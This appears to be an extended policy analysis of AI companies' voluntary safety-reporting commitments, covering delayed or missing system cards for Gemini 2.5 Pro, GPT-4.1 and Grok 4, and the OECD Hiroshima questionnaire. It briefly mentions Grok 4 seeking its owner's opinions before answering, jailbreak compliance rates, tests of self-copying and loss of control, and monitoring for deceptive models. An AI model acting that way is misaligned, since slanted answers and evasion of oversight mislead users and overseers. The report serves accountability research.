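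A model's release is also a bad time to require a careful report. Companies are often in a hurry to launch, and if the report has to be ready first, the staff writing it will be under pressure to finish quickly, even if they do it badly. The work might even give a company a small additional reason not to release a model at all.

The main argument for tying reports to public release is that everyone can see it happen. As Kwon and Casper observe, a public model attracts user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Outsiders therefore know when a report is due and can complain if it is late, as some system cards have been. Internal use attracts none of this attention, and it may not have a clear beginning. Staff might try a model on a few experiments in May and depend on it by July without anyone deciding to "deploy" it. Users also need a system card as soon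 as they can use the model, and one that arrives two months later helps them much less.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider two ways to report on internal models. A company could add a section to each system card, which would be convenient but could miss internal work that did not contribute to the released model. Or it could publish a separate report at regular intervals, whether or not it had released anything. They favour the second, with a new report every 90 days or whenever the company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

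The weakness of this proposal is that only the company would know whether a "significant change" had occurred. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can regard each step as too small to report. A fixed deadline does not depend on the company's judgement, and outsiders can tell when a report is overdue, although quarterly reports can miss a great deal when systems change daily. Visibility is therefore a good reason to prefer release to "significant change" as a trigger, but not to prefer it to a quarterly deadline.

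Some evidence suggests that reporting by period is practical. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises in 2026 to assess the risks at AI developers, one from February to March and another from August to October. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first assessment across several companies.

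Governments could have asked for both a system card at each release, mainly for users, and a regular report on internal models, for people worried about severe risks. California and New York have since passed laws that require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the three voluntary texts contain nothing similar.

### What companies could leave out

Under the sixth White House commitment, companies should report their safety evaluations, but those on dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible to publicly disclose" them. This is the commitment's only explicit limit. The White House did not repeat it for the results of adversarial testing, though it presumably did not want companies to publish a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make nerve gas. The commitment makes no exception for trade secrets or commercial harm.

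The fourth Hiroshima action, on sharing information with other developers, authorities and the public, ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." The action on transparency reports has no such protection, though a company might argue that the sentence covers those reports as well, since they also inform the public. But a poor test result is not intellectual property merely because it is embarrassing. An organisation would rarely need the exception anyway, because the G7 only suggested what the reports might include.

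The Seoul signatories have the broadest grounds for secrecy. Paragraph VII lets them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They promised transparency "except insofar as" it would do disproportionate harm, so they should remove the harmful details and publish the rest. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* is too generous to the companies when it takes the paragraph to mean that they would not have to provide any information in such cases. Signatories should also share what they remove with trusted actors, whereas a company that withholds a dangerous result under the sixth White House commitment does not have to show it to anyone.

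Suppose Alder discovers that model C can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Alder has no good reason to publish the prompts that produced this help. Whether to publish the finding is a harder question, because it would warn the public but might tell a terrorist which model to try. Under the White House commitments, Alder would ask whether publication was responsible. Under the Seoul commitments, it would ask whether the added risk was out of proportion to the benefit. If it kept the finding secret, it should still tell a trusted actor, such as its home government.

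Now suppose Alder's real worry is that the finding would put off investors. The sixth White House commitment doesn't allow it to withhold the finding for that reason. Under the Seoul commitments, Alder could call the finding commercially sensitive, but it would also have to argue that the harm to its business outweighed the public's interest in knowing about the virus, which few companies would want to do openly.

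However, they would not have to make it openly, because under all three texts the company itself applies the exception. None of the governments appointed anyone to review these decisions, and a company does not have to reveal that it has left something out. A trusted actor that saw the full results could form its own view, but the Seoul signatories gave it no power to publish them or overrule the company. Charnock and colleagues likewise expect that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, companies will decide which parts of their reports on internal models to make public and which to share privately.

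Governments could have reduced this problem, without forcing anyone to publish dangerous details, by asking each company to mark its omissions, give the reason for each and name any outside body that had seen the full version. Readers would still have to trust the company's judgement about what was too dangerous to publish, but they would know that a test had taken place and whom to ask about it.

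## Did companies publish a report with each new model?

The large AI developers published some kind of report on most of their leading models, but several reports came weeks after the model's public release, and many left out safety test results. The fullest count covers the sixteen White House signatories at the end of 2024, but it does not measure how late the reports were. Three cases from 2025 are more informative about delays.

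### The count at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no items, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They searched company documents by hand and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team decided the score. On average, the companies met 53% of the items.

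Companies averaged 64% on the seven items about public reporting. They did better only on watermarking, where many earned full marks because their main models produce no images or audio.

| What the company had to report | Companies credited, of 16 | What Wang and colleagues required |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 16 | Public documentation of the main model |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 | Unintended or prohibited uses |
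| Limitations | 12 | Limits of this model, not of AI in general |
| Suitable uses | 12 | Intended uses |
| Risks to society | 7 | Effects on matters such as fairness and bias |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | Tests for severe dangers, such as weapons |
| Adversarial testing | 5 | Results as well as methods |

The strength of the wording partly explains this pattern. The bottom two items are ones that companies only "should" include. But companies promised a discussion of societal risks in the heading of the sixth commitment, and fewer than half of them provided one.

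Self-interest seems to explain more. A company has to describe what its model can do in order to sell it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on abilities to market forces. A company also needs to tell customers what they may not do. Nine of the fifteen companies credited for unsuitable uses earned the point with terms of service, a licence or a usage policy, which they would probably have written without any promise to the White House. Publishing a list of the ways testers defeated its safeguards brings a company no such commercial reward. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their red-teaming but did not publish the results. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned both of the bottom two points.

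The next table gives each company's score on the seven reporting items and on all thirty items. The paper gives conflicting overall scores for Palantir and Scale AI, and the table uses the scores that fit the paper's reported average.

| Company | Model or product scored | Reporting items met, of 7 | Items missed | All 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 5 | Limitations, suitable uses | 83% |
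| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | None | 80% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 6 | Adversarial testing | 77% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 5 | Societal risks, safety evaluations | 73% |
| Amazon | Nova | 6 | Adversarial testing | 67% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 5 | Societal risks, adversarial testing | 67% |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 6 | Safety evaluations | 53% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 6 | Safety evaluations | 50% |
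| Salesforce | XGen | 4 | All three risk items | 50% |
| Palantir | AIP | 3 | Limitations and all three risk items | 47% |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 5 | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing | 43% |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 3 | Limitations and all three risk items | 40% |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 3 | Suitable uses and all three risk items | 37% |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | 3 | Suitable uses and all three risk items | 37% |
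| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | All three risk items | 37% |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | 1 | Everything except abilities | 13% |

OpenAI came first overall but behind five other companies on public reporting. It did not get the point for suitable uses because its policies listed only prohibited uses. It also did not get the point for limitations, because the o1 system card described various safety problems but did not give a comprehensive account of what the model does badly. The second judgement seems harsh, given that Cohere earned the same point by naming the languages its model supports, and Google with a short section at the end of a technical report.

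The scoring of societal risks is also hard to follow. OpenAI received credit partly for testing whether o1 could help with weapons, while Meta received none for similar tests because it had not reported on fairness or bias. Changing a few such decisions would reorder companies with similar scores but would not close the gap between the top and bottom of the first table.

The strict standard for safety evaluations makes more difference. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety results, but not on the severe dangers that Wang and colleagues required. If any published safety evaluation had been enough, ten companies would have passed instead of five. The sixth commitment gives some support for the stricter standard because it mentions dangerous capabilities. But it also lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, so the lack of a published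 weapons test doesn't prove that a company broke the commitment.

For most of the thirty items, a zero can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. Inflection, for instance, might have an excellent insider-threat programme, which it never promised to describe publicly. This explanation is much weaker for the seven reporting items, because the companies promised to publish that information. The researchers might still have missed a document, and they complain that companies bury some documents deep in their websites.

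A point does not measure quality. Amazon earned its point for safety evaluations by reporting that it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic earned the same point by reporting results on cyberattacks and on whether a model could copy itself and operate independently.

The scores do not show whether companies reported on each new model, because the researchers scored only one model or product per company. A company could score seven out of seven and publish nothing about its other releases. Google's score rests on Gemini 1.0, from December 2023. The researchers also did not check whether a report was ready when the model came out.

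### Google and the "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published no safety results with it. According to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and meant to collect feedback from a limited rollout before the full launch. Doshi also said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch. But a few days before Doshi's statement, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

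The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after release, and contained only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, reports that a longer document followed in late June.

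Google advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025), so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to need a report, even under the narrowest reading of the White House commitments. The "experimental" label doesn't help Google's case much either, because the sixth commitment covers public releases and the model was available to the public.

Google's better defence is that the White House commitments set no deadline, so a card published three weeks late still counts. Google might also have worried that test results for an early version would mislead people about the final one. However, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, describes the version that received a card in April as essentially the same model as the early one. If Google had already tested the model in March, it could have published those results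 marked as provisional.

On 29 August 2025, 60 parliamentarians from across the UK accused Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI laboratory, of breaching the Seoul commitments. Three more names have since joined them on PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). They asked Google to:

- accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for its safety reports
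- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

The parliamentarians relied mainly on paragraph VIII, which covers the role of outsiders in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part. According to PauseAI, none of the reports that Google published up to June named its outside testers.

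Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the one about lateness. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks before they deploy it, which Google says it did, but not to publish the assessment by then. Paragraph VIII is not explicit about individual models, so Google might have met it with a general description of how it works with outsiders. But Google declined to tell a journalist whether a government had tested the model, which is difficult to reconcile with a promise to explain the role of governments. The answer mattered because people could have assumed that the institute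 had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro before millions of people used it, and it had not.

### OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not intend to write one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Nolan reports that OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

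The White House commitments can reasonably be read as exempting GPT-4.1 under both the July and the September scope, unless the benchmark for the July scope is still the original GPT-4.

OpenAI has a weaker case under the Hiroshima code, which it presents itself as following, because the code also covers models less capable than a company's best. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some of OpenAI's existing models, so software developers had a reason to adopt it and would have wanted to know its weaknesses. OpenAI probably kept its promise to the White House, but that promise was too narrow to help those developers.

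OpenAI has also been late. It released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also came 22 days after the model's release.

### xAI's silence on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a date given in Microsoft's online catalogue of models, and also published no card. For the article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), Nolan asked the company whether a card existed or would appear, and received no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had skipped testing and wrote that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI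 had run and whether it had done them properly. No outsider could answer.

People soon found for themselves that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged this in a post on X and published the changes it had made to the model's instructions. Microsoft, which offered Grok 4 to its own customers, gave them safety information that xAI had not. It warned them that in its tests the model was "less aligned" than others in the same service and scored lower on safety.

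xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report on the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than the date suggests. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, the author describes it as the company's first model card, so earlier versions of Grok had none.

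Of the three companies, xAI had promised the least. It never signed the White House commitments, so its main promise to report on individual models was the single clause in the Seoul text. Critics could fairly say that it had ignored that clause for more than a year.

### What newer reports contain

xAI has since published cards more regularly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025, when the model was already available to the public. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company tested for malicious use and loss of control, and assessed whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

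xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, writes in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (14 July 2026) that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail capabilities. About half of it covers coding, office work, research and web search, and the other half reports safety results. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments and 90.9% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. When testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks to get past a model's safeguards, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. Wang and colleagues would probably have given the card both points that most companies missed in 2024.

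xAI is more forthcoming when comparison helps to sell the model. It sets Grok beside rivals' models on nearly every test of coding and office work. For biology and jailbreaks it gives Grok's score alone. It also describes Grok's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold beside the results, so readers cannot tell how close the model came.

OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5 on the day of its release. For GPT-5.1, it issued an addendum to that report with updated results on its standard safety tests. The tests now cover conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and with users who become unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. Neither problem appears in the 2023 texts, which shows that companies can report on more than the commitments list. An addendum is sensible for a modest update, but a reader who wants a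 complete account has to find and read the original report too.

Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are further evidence that cards have become routine at some companies. Cards still vary widely in length and detail. Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4, released in 2025, as about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety researchers criticised both cards.

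### Falling scores for openness

Companies can publish a model card for every model and still become less open about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a study led by Stanford researchers, gave thirteen companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, which none of the three sets of commitments required them to disclose.

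The drop is partly due to changes in method. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that the researchers changed their criteria for the first time since 2023. They added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may have pulled the average down. The new companies cannot explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though harder questions might explain some of that fall.

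Companies' scores also varied widely around the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM at the top. High scores on the index don't necessarily mean that a company kept the White House commitments, because a company can be very open about how it made a model and much less open about whether the model is dangerous. A year before it came first, IBM had missed the point for safety evaluations because it published no results on weapons.

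Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) used reports that seven of the thirteen companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had submitted. The researchers compiled the reports on Anthropic, xAI and four others themselves. The scores for Google and Meta concern Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, so they don't show how much those companies published about their 2026 models.

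### Did the pledges cause companies to publish?

The leading companies were already doing much of what they promised. Researchers, several of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments.

Differences between signatories are weak evidence about the effect of signing. Across all thirty items, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the first group's extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had reported only its models' abilities by the end of that year, though even five months was enough time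 to list suitable uses as well.

xAI looks at first like evidence that the pledges worked, because the one company among these three that had not signed the White House commitments was also the slowest to publish a card. But companies that already valued openness may have been more willing to sign. And xAI's promise in Seoul did not produce a card for Grok 4 on time.

The press criticised xAI in July 2025. In August, EU rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply, and xAI published its safety framework together with its first model card. The Seoul commitments may have had an indirect influence on the card, since xAI had promised the framework in Seoul and presents the card's tests as part of it. There is no good way to separate that influence from the effects of the press criticism and the EU rules.

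Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. Measuring the effect of the pledges would have required scoring the same companies before and after they signed, but Wang and colleagues scored them only once. They suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should publish an account of what they did to meet it, partly so that readers can tell whether anything changed. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, which helps readers find the evidence but doesn't show which actions Anthropic would have taken anyway.

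The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest sign that the pledges had some influence. In April 2025 a journalist asked Google about the UK institute's role and got no direct answer. In August, after parliamentarians had quoted Google's promise to it, the company named four outside testers and said when the institute had received the model. Press attention may have contributed, but press questions alone had not been enough in April. The pledges probably did more to help critics get missing information than to lead companies to start writing system cards.

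## What has the OECD questionnaire on the Hiroshima code produced?

By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had published 60 reports through the OECD questionnaire. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telephone companies, consultancies and a school. The reports show how each organisation describes its own risk management, but readers can rarely tell from them which of two organisations manages risk better, or whether either does what it describes. A new version of the questionnaire, launched in May 2026, has made the answers easier to count but not much easier to check.

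### A reporting system for a code without signatories

The Hiroshima code began without a list of members. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop a way of monitoring who applied it. The OECD then drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups, and piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to an official summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit other companies' AI.

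After the pilot, the G7 planned to reduce overlap with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participants. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, a company made a promise and then owed a report, whereas an organisation shows that it accepts the Hiroshima code mainly by filing a report. A company that files nothing therefore breaks no promise, and critics can't hold it to the code as British parliamentarians held Google to the Seoul commitments.

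The OECD opened the form in February 2025 and then set a first deadline in a blog post, *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025). The earliest report on the OECD's public list is dated 15 February and comes from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all have reports dated 15 April, the day of the deadline. There were 19 reports by 23 April and 25 by the end of the year.

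To take part, an organisation must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This appears to exclude Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, so readers can't use the questionnaire to compare American companies with some of their main foreign rivals.

### What the OECD asked

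The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered identifying risks, managing risks and securing systems, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits such as education. The OECD set no page limit and estimated in its instructions that an organisation would need three to four hours to complete the form, depending on how easily it could gather the information.

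Most of the questions are open. In the blank form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, only one question has a yes-or-no box, about whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. But 14 of the 39 questions begin with "Does your organization", so a company could answer them truthfully with "yes" and a sentence or two of reassurance. Some questions also cover several matters at once. In one box, organisations have to explain whether they use metrics to evaluate risk, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities and whether they reward people for doing so.

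OpenAI's reply to that question is a good example of what such a form produces. The company listed some metrics it used, such as the frequency of flagged outputs and differences in performance between demographic groups, but gave no values for them. It directed readers to its system cards and research for more. This was an adequate answer, because the OECD had asked only whether OpenAI used metrics and with what caveats.

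The OECD asked organisations which kinds of information they include in their public documents, with red-teaming results as one of the options, but it did not ask for the results of any safety test. Anthropic replied that its public documents included everything on the list. Readers would have to consult Anthropic's system cards to check this claim.

The yearly updates are not tied to model releases, so a company's answers can become outdated before the next update. Anthropic's answers from April 2025 cite the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company did not publish its next report until October 2026.

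The OECD publishes the answers in full, but it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential, proprietary or sensitive, and they do not have to mark where they have left something out.

On the page that lists the reports, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication, and that its recognition of a participant is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Under the rules for the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD may ask an organisation for supporting information that it will not publish, which is the closest the system comes to an inspection. The OECD's name above a report therefore does not make the contents more reliable than if the company had posted them on its own website.

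### The first round of reports

The fullest study of the first round is Brookings's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its team of ten, which included Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter, read the 24 reports available by late November 2025. The Indian IT company Infosys filed the twenty-fifth on 29 December. The team also received 110 survey responses, with researchers the largest group of respondents, and interviewed designers of the questionnaire, practitioners and civil society representatives.

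The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues that lists the length of each. Microsoft wrote 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28, MGOIT 22 and Anthropic 10. Fayston Preparatory School in Korea wrote 14, more than Anthropic. Length is a poor guide to content, however. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

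Anthropic mostly did not answer the questions on the form itself. In 32 of its 39 answers, it only directed readers to other pages, nearly always sections of the Transparency Hub on its website. About a third of the 24 organisations used links extensively, and Bogen and colleagues found that some used them to add detail while others used them instead of an answer. Large firms with many public documents tended to link, while small firms tended to write out their answers. The researchers suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail on the form even though they have the capacity to give more.

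A list of links loses the main advantage of a shared questionnaire over a company's own website, which is that everybody answers the same question in the same place. It also makes Anthropic's report a poor record of how its practices have developed, because web pages change. Somebody who follows the links in late 2026 can't assume they show what the company had written in April 2025. Anthropic does have a reasonable defence, since copying the same text into several places wastes time and the copies soon disagree. A company that keeps one well-organised page up to date may serve readers better than one that writes a long report and forgets about it.

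Organisations also disagreed about what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen reported on practices across the whole company, ten combined this with information about particular models, and one focused more on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. If two companies both write that outside experts test their models before release, one may be describing a rule for all its products and the other its experience with a single flagship model. A reader comparing the answers could easily conclude that the companies do the same thing.

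Some companies' answers can still be compared. OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside testers, and pointed to the system card for its o1 model for some of the findings. Google wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that outside groups, including "a government body", had tested Gemini 1.5. Some testers worked full time and others one or two days a week. Google gave more detail than OpenAI about the testers' hours but did not name the groups.

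The reports were less useful for finding out what companies had done. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. Google, for example, wrote that it "may" apply automated monitoring to models at risk of deceiving people, so readers cannot tell whether it had ever done so. Organisations also described red-teaming and safety evaluations without giving figures, such as error rates, that would show whether these worked.

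A clear account of a practice can still mislead if it is too general. Google described gradual release as a critical way to reduce risk. It tests a model internally, then gives it to trusted outsiders, and then opens it to a small share of users. Google did not specify how long each stage should last. It had opened the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its free users a few weeks earlier, and readers cannot tell from the questionnaire whether it completed these stages first.

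The questionnaire's design partly explains this. Bogen and colleagues note that the OECD created it to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work, and that this naturally encouraged broad descriptions. Yet in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, its introduction to the first version, the OECD promised "transparent, comparable information" about risk management. The first round was transparent in that anyone could read it, but much of it was not comparable.

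About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the questionnaire but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped to develop it had filed a report, and unfamiliarity with the form can't explain why the rest had not.

### What participants thought of it

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It is more useful as a picture of the industry than as a guide to any one company. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary, found that companies with consumer products publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but watermarks and similar tools were still mostly pilots at larger firms. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger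 extra safeguards.

The OECD also found that larger technology firms had more advanced methods of evaluating risk. This may well be right, but the evidence is the firms' own descriptions, and larger firms can afford better writers, who could make their methods look more advanced. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article for MLex, noted that the reports varied widely and attributed part of the variation to the unstructured form.

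Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mainly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and described what they heard in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's website. The participants had five audiences in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own employees. Some wanted to show that they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure clients. This helps explain why the reports are so uneven. A company writing for a corporate customer has little reason to include what a safety researcher would want, and the OECD had not told participants which audience to write for.

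Many of the companies said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it. Staff from different departments had to agree on terms and work out who was responsible for what. Participants also told the OECD that communication between technical, legal and executive teams had improved. If they are right, the questionnaire may have improved safety in ways that nobody outside these companies can observe. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from organisations that volunteered and had some interest in presenting the exercise as worthwhile.

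At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead to reports written for show. The OECD added that a ranking could penalise honesty. This could happen if a scorer deducts marks for failures, because a company that admits its monitoring missed an attack would do worse than one that writes only that it monitors for attacks.

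But a scorer can give credit for disclosing a failure, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index already rates companies on openness, not safety. The objection also came from the people who would have been scored. As Bogen and colleagues point out, companies with good practices get little reward for publishing them unless there is some way to compare reports. They suspect that some companies will resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. The better conclusion from Tokyo is that a ranking should reward detail and candour, not that ranking should be abandoned.

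### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The revision kept the seven themes but changed how organisations answer. In several places they now tick boxes and explain their choices in free text, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can count the ticks and consult the explanations for the reasoning behind them.

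The OECD (2026) also said that the new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. This deals with one of the main complaints about the first round. The OECD also added questions on AI agents and let organisations refer to tools in its online catalogue.

The first results come from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, gives these figures for the 26:

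| Reported practice | Organisations, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific ways to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| Coverage of agents in risk management across a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not only the model | 8 |

The bottom row is probably the most important. A model that misreads a request can do limited damage if it only answers questions, but it might delete files or send money to the wrong person once a company connects it to email and a bank account. The eight organisations look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the systems and workflows it is part of. One of them, a firm with fewer than ten employees, considers what each tool "could do without human action".

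This is an improvement on the first version. The figures also show that six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, and anyone can look up which ones. In 2025, a reader would have had to search pages of prose to find this out, and might still have been unsure whether a company had no such practice or had not mentioned it.

The respondents were volunteers, so the figures do not show that 77% of all companies with agents have ways to identify the risks. Each organisation counts once, although some of the 26 have a handful of agents for internal research and others have built agents into thousands of product releases. The figures also do not measure how well a practice works. An organisation that spends an afternoon a year discussing what its agents might do wrong could truthfully appear among the 20, alongside one that employs a team to attack its agents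 every day.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to, or which of their safeguards addresses which risk. A company could describe its risk management process at length without naming a single risk. If it reports that it filters training data, employs red-teamers and monitors users, a reader worried about cyberattacks can't tell whether any of these measures addresses that risk.

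The paper recommends that organisations report against a fixed list of controls and state which risks each control is for. The US standards agency NIST already has such a list, with 72 categories of practice, and others have adapted it for general-purpose AI and for agents. Reports would be longer, but readers would have the same list for every company and could see what was missing. Reporting this way would be more useful than adding tick-boxes about whether an organisation has a process.

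The OECD (2026) again promised "comparable information" in its press release for version 2.0. It is closer to keeping that promise than it was in 2025, at least for information on which practices organisations say they have. It plans a fuller analysis of the reports and has moved the cut-off for that from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

### Which large developers took part

The public list makes it easy to check who has reported. The table below covers the fifteen Seoul signatories with headquarters in OECD member countries, because governments have shown most interest in their safety practices. "Pledged" means the company was one of more than 50 organisations that had promised by May 2026 to complete the new version.

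| Company | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November | Pledged to use version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Yes | No |
| Google | April | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | April | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | April | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | October | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |
| IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, xAI | No | No | No |

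Google's row is based on two American entries, one from each year, that have no name in a copy of the OECD's list stored on 30 November 2026. The 2025 entry is certainly Google's, because its date of 18 April matches the one on Google's report. The 2026 entry is probably Google's too, because the OECD's alphabetical list of pledges has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would fall.

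Amazon and Mistral are the two large developers that pledged to complete version 2.0 but had not reported by the end of November. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had reported by then, so the two were not unusual, and they still had time because the OECD accepts reports throughout the year. But Amazon's only report was already 13 months old, and under the pilot's rules the OECD may remove an organisation from its branded page if it goes more than a year without completing the questionnaire. Anthropic reported even though it was not on the list of pledges, so a pledge was not a very good guide to who would report.

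More than half of the companies in the table have never filed a report. None of them has broken a promise by not filing, but their absence limits what the questionnaire can add. Meta and xAI, which published some of the least detailed or most delayed system cards of 2025, have filed no reports with the OECD. Readers knew much less about the practices of these two, but have only received one more document from companies that already publish a good deal.

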